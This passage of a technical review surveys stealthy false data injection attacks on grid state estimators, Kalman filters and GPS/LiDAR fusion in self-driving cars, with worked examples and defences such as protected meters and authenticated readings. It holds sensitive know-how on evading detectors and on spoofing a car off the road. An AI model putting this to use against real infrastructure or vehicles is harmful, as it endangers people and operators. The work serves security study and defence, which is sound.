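So far the attacker's changes have added nothing to the residual. But the residual of unaltered readings is usually below the threshold, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the difference in what they call a *generalized* attack. If τ is the threshold for the length of the residual, the difference is τₐ = τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖. The attack is sure to pass if ‖a − Hc‖ ≤ τₐ, so the altered readings no longer need to fit together exactly.

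This matters most to attackers who control too few meters for an exact attack. An attacker who controls only the first meter at the junction can change its reading by up to 1.73τₐ and be sure to pass, because a change of δ adds at most 0.58δ to the length of the residual. This moves x₁ by up to 1.15τₐ. The error from an exact attack has no limit, but Liu and colleagues proved that the largest error from this kind of attack is always τₐ multiplied by a constant that depends on the grid and on which meters the attacker controls.

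In the simulations, the attacker controlled a random tenth of the meters or fewer, too few for an exact attack. When the room left was a tenth of the threshold, the largest combined error in all state variables averaged less than 1 in the 9-bus grid but more than 10 in the 300-bus grid. Liu and colleagues set the threshold to a fixed value for illustration, so the sizes of these errors mean little. The comparison between grids is more informative, although larger grids also have more variables in which errors can accumulate. With a tenth of the meters, the attacker could shift about 90% of the variables in the 300-bus grid by no more than 2, but a few by as much as 8.5. A grid may therefore have a few weak points that don't show up in an average over all variables.

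### What the linear model leaves out

Liu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to learn a grid's configuration and reach its meters. They also concede that experienced operators might notice something wrong even without an alarm, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, so attacks based on it may have little effect there. In a 2009 report they warned that undetected errors could grow in later processing and have catastrophic consequences, but by 2011 they had concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

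Most commercial estimators use the full, non-linear equations for alternating current, written z = h(x) + e. Tran, Pota and colleagues (2020), in *Designing False Data Injection Attacks Penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System*, tested 100 random attacks of the form a = Hc on a commercial program with a simulated 9-bus grid. The program failed to find an estimate in 46 cases. It found one in the other 54, but none of those attacks went completely undetected. The program also flagged some genuine readings as bad.

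The principle behind the attack still works in the non-linear model. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (Basumallik, 2020) describes a version due to Hug and Giampapa, in which the attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings they control. This is again the difference between what the meters would show in two possible states. In the linear model that difference is Hc whatever the current state, but in the non-linear model it depends on x̂, so the attacker also needs live data to know the present state of at least the part of the grid under attack.

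Tran and colleagues built eight attacks on the non-linear equations, and all eight passed. The attacks falsified the voltage angle at one bus by between half a degree and two degrees, which required changes to 34 of the 48 readings. The simulated readings contained almost no noise. In the samples the researchers examined, the sum of squared, scaled residuals was around a thousandth or less, whereas ordinary meter noise would give about 31. The experiment therefore shows that the false readings agreed with each other, but it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work with real meters.

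Attacks on more realistic software can also succeed. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which false data biased a state-of-the-art control-centre estimator by more than 50% of the nominal value without triggering an alarm. Tran and colleagues' linear attacks probably failed partly because they were large, since a linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that large changes can cause a non-linear estimator to raise an alarm or find no solution.

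### Attackers with an incomplete picture of the grid

Much of the later work drops the assumption that the attacker knows H. Teixeira, Amin and colleagues (2010) considered an attacker whose model is partial or out of date. Suppose an attacker at the junction wants to raise x₂ by 1 but believes that the third meter registers only 90% of x₂. They raise the second reading by 1 and the third by 0.9, which leaves a mismatch of 0.1, well below the limit of 0.34 for precise meters. Raising x₂ by 10 in the same way leaves a mismatch of 1, and the attack will almost certainly fail. A rough model is therefore good enough to introduce small errors but not large ones.

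Even without a plan of the grid, an attacker can learn how the meters are related from recorded readings. At the junction, enough recordings would show that the third reading is always close to the sum of the other two. Basumallik describes *blind* attacks that extract such patterns statistically, including one by Yu and Chin that proved almost stealthy. The patterns show which changes fit together, but not which state variable a given change will move or by how much, so a blind attacker may be able to cause an error but not choose which one.

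Recorded patterns also go out of date when the grid changes. Operators can exploit this by deliberately altering the properties of some lines, a method known as moving-target defence.

Islam and Takiddin (2026) combine several of these restrictions in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*. Their attacker does not know the grid's internal details or the detector, can overwrite only some sensors, and uses a learned approximation of the power flows against a non-linear estimator. They argue that studies which give the attacker control of every sensor can overstate the danger, because in practice the false readings must also agree with the genuine ones that still reach the estimator.

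### Protecting some of the meters

The most direct defense against the attacks Liu and colleagues described is to protect some meters from tampering, for example with guards, video monitoring or tamper-proof communication. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting a *basic* set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect attacks of the form a = Hc. A basic set has just enough meters for the operator to work out the whole state.

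If the attacker cannot change the readings of the protected meters, the entries of Hc for those meters must be zero. If the protected meters determine the state, this forces c to be zero, so there is no attack. Otherwise, the attacker can change the undetermined part of the state without affecting any protected reading. Any two of the three meters at the junction form a basic set. If the operator protects only the third, the attacker can still raise the first reading and lower the second.

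Protecting a basic set is expensive because it has as many meters as there are state variables, so a large grid may need several hundred. Bi and Zhang therefore looked for the cheapest way to protect only the variables that matter most, such as those at heavily loaded substations. They proved that protecting a set of meters protects a given group of variables if and only if those meters are enough to determine the group. At the junction, protecting only the first meter protects x₁ but leaves x₂ exposed.

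Finding the smallest such selection is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Bi and Zhang represented the grid as a graph and developed an approximate method that came close to the best selection in their simulations. It handled the 300-bus grid in seconds, while their exact method might take days. The order in which operators secure the meters of a basic set also matters, because a random order may leave many variables open to attack until the programme is almost finished.

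Protecting a basic set limits the error that the generalized attack can cause, but does not stop the attack. If the first two meters at the junction are protected, an attacker with access to the third can still change its reading by as much as the threshold allows. The operator can reduce the possible error by using more precise meters and a tighter threshold.

### Finding the weak meters

An operator deciding which meters to protect may want to know which readings are easiest to falsify. Sandberg and colleagues proposed two *security indices* for each meter. The first is the smallest number of meters, including the target, that an attacker must alter to falsify the target's reading without changing the residual. The second is the smallest total change across all readings per unit of change in the target. The second index matters because non-linearity affects large changes.

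Sandberg and colleagues applied these ideas to a small grid with four buses and five meters. One meter measured the flow to a bus that no other meter covered. Its first index was 1, so an attacker could falsify it without altering any other meter. The index was 2 for two other meters and 3 for the remaining two, which measured the same line from opposite ends.

Engineers usually judge a reading's redundancy by counting how many others contribute to its estimate. In this example, altering two readings was enough to falsify the estimate for one of the meters with index 2, even though that estimate drew on four of the five readings. The extra readings help against random noise, but most of them do not hinder an attack. In a larger example, Sandberg and colleagues found that high redundancy forced the attacker to make larger changes, although still to relatively few meters.

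The first index is hard to compute for a large grid. *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, but that some cases are easier. If the grid has meters everywhere, the paper's method computes the index exactly and efficiently. For other grids, it gives an approximation. The index is useful for deciding where to put encryption first, but a high index only means that an attack needs many meters. If all of those meters send their data through the same poorly protected computer, an attacker who breaks into it can alter all their readings.

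### Knowing which states are likely

Besides the current readings and H, an operator usually knows that some states are far more likely than others, because demand follows daily and seasonal patterns. Liu and colleagues mention a Bayesian method by Kosut and others that uses this prior knowledge. Suppose x₁ is normally about 5 at a certain hour, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A false shift of 1 is then four standard deviations, which is very suspicious even though the residual is zero.

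The quality of the forecast limits this method. If x₁ normally varies with a standard deviation of 2, the same shift is half a standard deviation, too small to stand out. A storm or a power-plant failure can also produce a real state that is very unlikely under the forecast, and that is when operators most need to trust their estimate. Attackers who know the usual pattern can choose a false state that fits it.

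Learned detectors use the same kind of knowledge but derive it from past data. An *autoencoder*, for example, is a neural network that compresses readings and reconstructs them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a poor reconstruction raises an alarm. Unlike the residual test, such a detector can in principle flag a state that is physically possible but unusual for the grid.

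Attackers can train the same kind of network. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that autoencoders can generate false readings so close to the normal pattern that they pass both the residual test and detectors that look for anomalies over time. Its proposed defence combines patterns learned from data with the layout of the grid, in particular the loops formed by its lines. This may expose a blind attacker whose learned model is slightly wrong. It would not expose an attacker with an exact model, since a true a = Hc attack satisfies every physical relation in the linear model, including those around the loops.

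Other detectors look for traces of how the false data were made. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the noise missing from readings produced by deep learning. Real meters always disagree a little, so a residual can be suspiciously small as well as suspiciously large. But an attacker who adds Hc to the genuine readings keeps their noise and would leave no such trace. Small injections are also hard to detect because they are easily lost in the grid's normal variation, and *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) focuses on detecting them.

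It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders are ahead, partly because the tests are small and difficult to compare. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) generates attacks with models that include the physics of the grid. It tests these attacks on grids of 14 and 30 buses, against the residual test and an autoencoder that also considers earlier readings. A numerical comparison with other attack generators was impossible because their code is not public.

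Evasion rates can also be misleading. An attack that changes nothing evades every detector, and one that moves a voltage angle by a hundredth of a degree may escape detection nearly as often. Islam and Takiddin therefore argue that a study should judge an attack by its effect on the estimate as well as by how often it evades detection. Similarly, a detector's high detection rate means little if the attacks it misses cause the largest errors.

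### No documented case on a working grid

There appears to be no documented case of someone misleading a working grid's state estimator with false readings that agreed with one another. The real attacks Basumallik lists are of other kinds. Industroyer, the malware chiefly responsible for a power failure in Ukraine, targeted switches, breakers and the communication between substations. BlackEnergy was designed to stop control systems from working. Others, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, hit nuclear facilities, hospitals and banks.

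Counts of attacks on the energy sector don't settle the matter either. In *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021) count 283 in the energy sector in 2019, out of 509 across all industrial control systems. But they call the same data vulnerabilities in one place and incidents in another, and a vulnerability is only a weakness that someone could exploit.

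The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would set off no alarm and might look like an ordinary operating error. A simpler explanation is also that an intruder who can already open breakers has little need to deceive the estimator to cause a blackout. Falsified estimates would be more useful to someone who wants to stay hidden, for instance to manipulate electricity prices, a possible motive that Bi and Zhang mention. They would also suit an attacker who wants the operators to do the damage. Tran and colleagues describe how a false surge on a line could lead the control room to disconnect it and cause an outage.

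## How far can small errors carry a tracking filter over time without an alarm?

An attacker who changes meter readings by Hc can move a least-squares estimate without changing any residual. A Kalman filter's estimate, however, is a prediction plus a share of the residual, so the attacker has to change the residuals to move it, and avoids an alarm only if the changes look like noise. Each step then moves the estimate only a little, but these shifts can accumulate.

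### Fifty small steps

Suppose a filter with a gain of 0.2 tracks a constant quantity and raises an alarm if a reading differs from its current estimate by more than 1.0. There is no noise, and the estimate starts out correct. An attacker replaces each reading with a value 0.9 above the current estimate, which never triggers the alarm. Each step raises the estimate by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so after 50 steps it is 9 units too high.

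The false readings have to keep rising for the error to keep growing. If they stayed 0.9 above the true value, the residuals would shrink as the estimate caught up, and the error would level off at 0.9. In the drifting attack, the fiftieth reading is 9.72 above the true value but only 0.9 above the prediction, which is already 8.82 too high.

A gain of 0.1 would halve the drift, but the filter would take about twice as long to follow a real change. A detector that adds up residuals over time would reveal that all fifty point the same way.

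How far the estimate drifts also depends on the system's dynamics. Suppose the state is multiplied by a fixed factor a at each step, and the filter uses the same factor to predict the next state. The prediction then multiplies any existing error by a before the next false reading adds another 0.18.

| Factor a | Example | Error after 50 steps | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A warm room cooling towards the outdoor temperature | 1.8 | Never more than 1.8 |
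| 1 | The position of a parked car | 9.0 | Grows by 0.18 per step |
| 1.1 | A pole tipping over | About 210 | Grows faster and faster |

### When the error has no limit

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied the general problem, with many state quantities and an attacker who controls only some of the sensors. A Kalman filter estimates the state of a linear system with Gaussian noise, and a controller acts on the estimates. In *Integrity attacks on cyber-physical systems* (2012), they treat the attack as a problem of constrained control. The attacker steers the estimation error much as an engineer steers a machine, with false readings as the controls and the detector as the constraint. In the example above, the error d changes by the rule

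dₖ = a·dₖ₋₁ + 0.2·rₖ,

and the attacker can choose any residual rₖ between −1.0 and 1.0.

The *reachable set* contains every error that the attacker can produce within the constraint. With a = 0.9, it lies between −2 and 2. With a = 1, it lies between −0.2k and 0.2k after k steps, so any error, however large, eventually becomes reachable. For a system with many state quantities, the set has many dimensions and is hard to compute exactly, so Mo and Sinopoli enclose it in an ellipsoid. The attacker cannot produce any error outside the ellipsoid, but may not be able to produce every error inside it.

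*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (2018) uses such ellipsoids to measure how secure a system is. One measure is the volume of the set of states the attacker can reach. Another is the distance from that set to the nearest critical state, in which the system is no longer safe. The distance is often more informative, because a car a metre off to the side may be in much more danger than one two metres further along its lane.

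The 2010 paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise the system without detection. Mo and Sinopoli later acknowledged that the proof of one theorem was wrong, but they stand by the theorem and have published a sketch of a proof. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) explains that systems in which the error can grow without limit are called *perfectly attackable*. The error can grow this way only if the system is unstable and the attacker controls the right sensors.

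A system is *unstable* here if some deviation in its state does not die out by itself. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) includes the borderline case of a = 1, in which a deviation neither grows nor shrinks. This definition covers the position of almost any vehicle, since only measurements can correct a wrong position estimate.

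A sensor helps limit the error only if its readings reveal that the error is growing. Suppose a vehicle has one position sensor and one speed sensor. An attacker who controls the position sensor can move the position estimate as far as they like, provided they do it slowly, because speed readings don't depend on where the vehicle is. An attacker who controls only the speed sensor can't do this, because the genuine position readings would increasingly disagree with the estimate. Adding a second, genuine position sensor would also limit the first attacker, but adding a second speed sensor would not.

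If a is greater than 1, the attacker needs only a tiny initial error. Suppose a = 1.1 and the attacker adds 0.001 to one reading, then increases the added amount by 10% per step, just as a real deviation would grow. The first residual changes by 0.001. Later residuals change even less, because the filter follows the false readings and the mismatch shrinks by 12% per step. After another hundred steps, the estimate is wrong by 13.8. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the residuals stay practically normal throughout.

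If a controller is holding the estimate at a target, a growing estimation error means that the real system is moving away from that target. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* that, as long as the changes in the residuals stay bounded, an attack can push the real state arbitrarily far only if it can also make the estimation error arbitrarily large.

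### What counts as undetected

Researchers disagree about what an attacker must do to count as undetected, and the choice makes a large difference to the results.

To compare the definitions, suppose the tracked quantity has a = 1 but wanders at random by about 0.1 per step, and normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best gain is then 0.2, as before. The threshold of 1.0 is two standard deviations, which gives a false alarm on 4.6% of steps, or about two in every 50.

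| Requirement | Attack | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | Every residual is 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Normal alarm rate | 48 residuals of 0.9 and two of 5 | 10.6 |
| No detector beats guessing by more than 20 percentage points | Normal noise plus a constant push of 0.036 | 0.36 in the chosen direction |
| No detector beats guessing at all | Readings from a simulation | Typically 1.0, in a random direction |

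Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, call an attack that raises no alarms a *zero-alarm* attack. They point out that it has an obvious signature, because the usual false alarms stop as soon as it begins. In the example, the chance of 50 normal steps without a false alarm is about 10%, so a silence that short is weak evidence of an attack. For 200 steps, the chance is about one in 11,000.

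Murguia and Ruths call an attack *hidden* if it leaves the alarm rate unchanged. This gives the attacker more freedom, because a residual's size doesn't affect the alarm rate once it exceeds the threshold. In the example, two alarms are expected, and the attacker uses them to make much larger changes to the readings. If the filter discards readings that raise an alarm, those two changes have no effect and the error is only 8.6.

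The definition does not limit how large a residual can be when it raises an alarm, so the reachable set is generally unbounded. Murguia and Ruths therefore calculate sets for attacks and noise that stay within a range with a chosen probability. They then adjust the filter's gain to shrink these sets.

The third approach considers every possible detector, including ones nobody has built. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) calls an attack *ε-stealthy* if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε. An attack with 50 residuals of 0.9 fails this test badly, because the average of 50 normal residuals has a standard error of 0.07, which puts an average of 0.9 almost 13 standard errors from zero.

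With ε at 20 percentage points, the attacker in the example can steer the estimate by only 0.36 in 50 steps. The possible drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so in 5,000 steps the attacker could move the estimate by 3.6. These figures assume that a detector can use the whole record and that the attacker adds the same push at every step.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) uses an earlier form of this definition, which limits how quickly evidence of an attack can grow. Khazraei and colleagues object that the evidence can still grow steadily, so a detector may eventually catch an attack that meets the definition. Their own limit applies however long the attack lasts.

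Even an attack that no detector can distinguish from normal operation may do harm. Bai and Gupta's *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* describes an attacker who simulates the system with freshly generated noise and replaces the real readings with simulated ones. The false readings have the same statistics as genuine ones, but the filter now tracks the simulation, and the real state drifts away from it. In the example, if the simulation starts from the filter's current estimate, the gap is typically about 1.0 after 50 steps and 2.0 after 200. Bai and Gupta show that the gap grows without limit if a has magnitude 1 or more. The attacker cannot control the gap's direction.

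Attacks on a controller's commands are different because the sensors are genuine and still measure what the system is doing. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* proves that an attacker who replaces the commands cannot make the estimates any worse if no detector can do better than guessing at whether there is an attack.

In a stable system, a compromised sensor can be worse than no sensor. Bai and Gupta calculate how much damage it can do. With a = 0.9 and the same gain and normal residuals as before, the filter's predictions are typically off by 0.22 without an attack, and would be off by 0.30 if the operator ignored the sensor. Simulated readings raise the error to 0.37. Reversing the sign of every genuine reading raises it to 0.47, and again no detector can notice, because positive and negative values are equally likely in this system.

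If the detector checks only the average size of the residuals, the attacker can do better by making every residual exactly one standard deviation, always in the same direction. The typical error is then 0.95. Bai and Gupta prove that this is the most damaging attack such a detector would miss if the attacker has no information about the state.

Sui and colleagues call an attack *strictly stealthy* if it leaves every residual unchanged, while Khazraei and colleagues use the term for an attack that no detector can catch more reliably than by guessing. Simulated readings meet only the second definition.

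### Replaying normal data

An attacker can replay recorded sensor readings instead of simulating them, which requires no model of the system. During the replay, the estimate reflects the system's past behavior, so the operator cannot see what the system is doing now.

The switch to the recording can still reveal the attack. In the example with a = 1 and no noise, if the first recorded reading is 2 units from the current estimate, the residuals are 2.0, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, and the first four trigger alarms. If the recording begins less than 1 unit from the estimate, there are no alarms.

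Replayed readings also do not react to new commands, so when the controller changes its commands, the filter predicts a response that the readings do not show. A replay is therefore easiest to hide in a plant that runs at the same settings for long periods.

The best-known industrial case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. Sui and colleagues write that it replaced the centrifuges' measurements with a sequence of normal data, so the fault detection system showed nothing wrong, and then sped the centrifuges up until they destroyed themselves. Their account is second-hand and contains at least one error. It places the centrifuges at the Bushehr nuclear power station, but Stuxnet attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz.

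Stuxnet is good evidence that attackers have used false normal readings to hide sabotage. The damage came from commands to the machines rather than from the false readings, so it is not an example of the gradual attacks described above.

### Showing a car the wrong position

In many newer systems, a neural network estimates part of the state from camera images. The image-classifier attacks described earlier change pixels only slightly, but Khazraei and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the camera's data has no reason to keep the changes small. The attacker can instead supply the image the camera would have taken if the vehicle were somewhere else.

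When the true state is x, the attacker shows the system images of a false state x − s and falsifies the other sensor readings to match. The offset s starts tiny and grows according to the system's dynamics, like the offset of 0.001 in the earlier example. The controller keeps the false state near its target, so the true state moves away from the target. Each image looks normal because it shows a state the system could be in.

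Khazraei and colleagues tested this in simulation on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. One neural network estimated the rod's angle from pictures, and another controlled the motor. A chi-squared detector compared the estimated angle and the measured rotation speed with the predictions of an extended Kalman filter, which handles non-linear systems. Starting from an offset of 0.001, the attack drove the rod into the unsafe region. The residuals stayed normal when the attacker's estimate of the state was accurate to within 0.05. An attacker with a worse estimate was easier to detect.

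The second simulation was of a car driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). One neural network steered it using dashboard camera images and a measurement of its heading, and another estimated its position in the lane. The attack shifted the picture of the road sideways by a gradually increasing amount, so the car steered to correct an error that did not exist. The researchers report that such a sequence of images can make the controller steer unsafely while remaining stealthy.

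According to the theory, a controller that returns the system to its target quickly also makes the attack harder to detect, because it quickly removes the small irregularity with which the attack begins. The damage depends mainly on how unstable the system would be without its controller. A less accurate perception network can make the attack easier to detect, but it also makes the system perform worse when there is no attack.

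The attack would be difficult to carry out on a real car. Khazraei and colleagues think physical tricks such as shining a laser at a sensor may not be enough, and the attacker would have to alter the camera's software or intercept its data. Their proofs also assume that suitable false images exist without showing how to make them. Shifting a picture of two lane markings is fairly simple, but altering images of a busy street would be much harder because the other cars and pedestrians would have to move consistently from one image to the next.

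### What the attacker has to know and control

The strongest of these results assume that the attacker knows the system's dynamics exactly, and even a small mistake can limit the attack. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% per step, but the attacker thinks it grows by 8% and increases the false offset at that rate. With a gain of 0.2, the residual shifts by about a tenth of the offset. This shift equals one standard deviation in the earlier example when the offset reaches 5, and the full alarm threshold when it reaches 10.

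Khazraei and colleagues show that an attacker who knows a linear system's dynamics does not need to know its current state, because the offset grows in the same way whatever the state is. In a non-linear system, an attacker who does not know the current state may have to choose between a large effect and a low risk of detection. None of Khazraei and colleagues' attacks requires knowledge of the noise or of the perception network.

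Which sensors the attacker can access matters just as much. Murguia and Ruths assume the attacker controls all of them and leave partial control to future work.

Most of these attacks also need uninterrupted control of the sensors. Jovanov and Pajic examined what happens if the attacker sometimes loses control because some readings carry a cryptographic code proving they are genuine. Adding a code to every reading may be impractical in a car, where a message on the basic version of the standard network holds only 64 bits of data.

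Suppose every tenth reading in the first, noiseless example is genuine. After nine false readings, the estimate is 1.62 too high, so the genuine reading produces a residual of −1.62 and sets off the alarm. To avoid this, the attacker has to bring the error back to 1.0 or less before each genuine reading. Even if the attacker pushes the residual up to the threshold in between, the error never exceeds 1.8.

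Jovanov and Pajic prove a general version of this result. If the filter receives genuine readings at suitable intervals, an attacker cannot make the error grow without limit unless they risk detection. This holds even if the attacker can falsify every sensor the rest of the time and knows when the genuine readings will come. In three simulated automotive systems, authenticating fewer than 10% of the messages was enough to keep control satisfactory during an attack.

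## Can gradual GPS spoofing take over a vehicle that also uses LiDAR and motion sensors?

Jovanov and Pajic's result suggests that an occasional genuine reading is enough to limit a drifting attack. A self-driving car gets genuine readings constantly, because it fuses GPS with a LiDAR position and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation, and a GPS spoofer controls neither. The survey *SoK*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists this kind of fusion as a defence that limits the error in the final position. But Jovanov and Pajic's filter raises an alarm when a genuine reading disagrees with the estimate, whereas a fusion filter often ignores such a reading as an outlier. After enough false GPS readings, the reading it ignores may be the genuine one.

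### How the filter comes to reject the honest sensor

This example uses the noiseless filter from the previous section, with a constant true value and a threshold of 1.0. The spoofed sensor now has a gain of 0.24, and there is also an accurate sensor with a gain of 0.20. At each step, the filter processes the spoofed reading, then the accurate one, and discards any reading more than 1.0 from its current estimate. The attacker sets each spoofed reading 0.9 above that estimate.

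The first false reading raises the estimate by 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216. The unspoofed sensor then removes a fifth of this error, which leaves 0.173. Each false reading adds the same amount, but the correction grows with the error, so the error rises more and more slowly. It would level off at 1.08, but it passes 1.0 first.

| Step | Error after the false reading | Does the filter use the honest reading? |
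|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 12 | 1.01 | No |
| 13 | 1.22 | No |
| 50 | 9.21 | No |

From step 12, nothing corrects the estimate, and the error grows by 0.216 per step without limit. Without an unspoofed sensor, the error would have reached 10.8 by step 50. The second sensor delays the attack by about seven steps.

If both gains are 0.20, the error levels off at 0.9 and the unspoofed sensor stays in use. In general, the error levels off at 0.9 times the ratio of the spoofed sensor's gain to the unspoofed sensor's gain, so a small shift in the gains determines whether the unspoofed sensor stays in use.

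Sensor noise can also determine whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the filter with equal gains has settled at an error of 0.9, and the LiDAR then gives a single reading that is 0.2 too low. The residual is −1.1, so the filter discards the reading. The next false GPS reading raises the error to 1.08, and the filter keeps rejecting the LiDAR even though its readings are accurate again. An attacker who could cause that one LiDAR error, which is harmless by itself, would get the same result.

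This simple filter would not recover if the attack ended at step 50, because it would reject genuine GPS readings as outliers too. A full Kalman filter's uncertainty grows while it rejects all readings, so it would eventually accept genuine readings again.

### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

Shen and colleagues discovered this reversal in 2020 and named it the *take-over effect*. They studied the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system in commercial use. The software normally locates a car to within about 5 cm.

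They began by looking for the largest error that GPS spoofing could cause. For each ten-second window of a four-minute recorded drive, they tried offsets of up to 10 metres and kept whichever moved the estimate furthest at each step. Even then, 71% of the attacks shifted the position by less than 50 cm. A car has to deviate by about 90 cm to leave a local road and by 2.4 metres to enter the oncoming lane. (Choosing the best offset one step at a time may miss slower sequences that go further, so these figures are not strict maxima.)

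On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the position estimate by more than 7.6 cm. The first false reading could move it by only about 6 cm, and five LiDAR readings arrived before the next GPS reading. Five unspoofed readings per false one would also protect the filter in the example above. The error would level off at 0.32, and an attacker could take over only if the unspoofed sensor's gain fell below about 0.05.

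In the real recording, though, deviations of more than 2 metres were possible in 14% of the windows. In all of these, the error grew exponentially, and the filter later rejected the LiDAR positions as outliers. In the example, the error grows by only a fixed amount per step. A car's filter also estimates velocity, and the false positions probably push that estimate in the same direction, which would explain the faster growth.

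Shen and colleagues traced most take-overs to periods when the filter's estimate or the LiDAR measurements had high uncertainty. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's estimate was uncertain and 12 times as high when the LiDAR measurements were. Uncertainty in the estimate makes the filter give more weight to each GPS reading, and uncertainty in the LiDAR measurements weakens the correction that follows.

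An attacker outside the car cannot observe these uncertainties, so Shen and colleagues' FusionRipper attack begins with a small constant GPS offset. The attacker follows the car and watches its position in the lane. If the car starts to drift, the filter is probably relying heavily on GPS, and the attacker increases the offset exponentially. The controller then steers the car in the direction opposite to the offset, as it did with Khazraei and colleagues' simulated car.

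On six recorded drives, the attack succeeded from at least 97% of starting points for leaving the road and at least 91.3% for entering the oncoming lane, if the attacker could keep it up for two minutes. Further tests on Apollo's own recording show how much depends on combining the two stages:

| Attack on Apollo's recording | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
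| Small constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Both stages, with three times the expected spoofing error | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Both stages, with the car's steering response included | 97.0% | 93.9% |

Some test conditions favoured the attacker. Shen and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on each drive and reported the best, which differed for every drive. When they chose the settings using four drives and tested them on a fifth, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. They also added the false positions to recorded data instead of transmitting signals, and assumed the attacker could track the car to within a few centimetres.

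Other test conditions made the attack harder. Five of the six recordings lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR positioning needs, so Shen and colleagues gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions. The local roads they chose from that dataset were also the ones where the filter's uncertainty was lowest. The high success rates on these drives suggest that the attack can take over a vehicle even when its LiDAR positioning is accurate.

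It is unclear how far the result extends to other companies' cars, because Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software that Shen and colleagues could obtain. The attack also worked on two filters built for general robotics, but these were so unstable that even random offsets usually succeeded.

### Is a growing offset still harmless by itself?

As in the earlier drifting attacks, the later false readings pass the filter's test only because of the ones before them. Sent alone, the fiftieth reading in the example would fail the test and have little effect, because an undisturbed filter would discard it.

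Even the weaker claim that each reading passes when it arrives is harder to support if the offset grows exponentially. The estimate in the example rises by 0.216 per step, so an offset that grows by a fixed percentage will soon get too far ahead of the estimate and fail the test, unless the estimate speeds up too. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the fused position moved far enough, whether or not the filter had accepted every false reading. Their success rates therefore don't show that every reading in the second stage passed the test.

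The small offsets at the start fit the definition better, and the attack seems to depend on them. In a later study of the same kind of attack, the larger initial offsets that had worked best for FusionRipper failed every time when the attacker skipped the waiting stage, while the smallest always succeeded.

### What the car's own motion adds

That later study, *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), argues that earlier work underestimated the effect of a car's speed and acceleration. Shen and colleagues had found no significant correlation between IMU readings and take-overs, but they analyzed only one drive. A controlled test in their paper did show that stronger acceleration increased the deviation, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

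The filter predicts the car's next position from the IMU. When the car accelerates, an error in the filter's estimate of the car's orientation also causes an error in the predicted velocity. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the gain for GPS positions, which is the weight the filter gives them, rose with acceleration, as if the false sensor's weight in the example had risen from 0.20 to 0.24.

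They then injected a constant false offset into noise-free simulated drives. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the estimate moved about 16% further than expected, and in fast, sharp turns up to 31% further. Turning at a steady 2 m/s made almost no difference. On a straight road, the shift was 21% smaller than expected at 1 m/s but 15% larger at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and it hardly increased at higher speeds.

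Removing GPS velocity from the fusion made the shift about 17% larger than expected at every acceleration tested. Velocity readings therefore seem to limit the error at low speed and lose this effect as the car goes faster. The change is modest compared with the exponential growth in a take-over. An attacker would probably use it mainly to time the attack, by watching for the car to pull away from a junction, since the filter's uncertainty can't be seen from outside.

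The Ghost Navigator attack starts when the car accelerates or cruises at a steady speed, without waiting for it to drift. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Apollo's fusion software, on the open-source Shenlan system, and on their own filter. On one Apollo recording, attacks during acceleration succeeded in 98% of attempts to force the car off the road and 92.7% of attempts to force it into the oncoming lane. Attacks during cruising succeeded in 91% and 85%, respectively. For all other combinations of system and dataset, every attempt succeeded.

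These figures are the best case for the attacker, because the researchers first searched for the most effective starting point and settings, then used them to repeat the attack 100 times. They also gave the spoofed signal an uncertainty near the lowest in the data, which makes the filter weight it more heavily, whereas Shen and colleagues had used the median.

A direct comparison with FusionRipper, with realistic errors added, gave lower rates:

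| | Ghost Navigator | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
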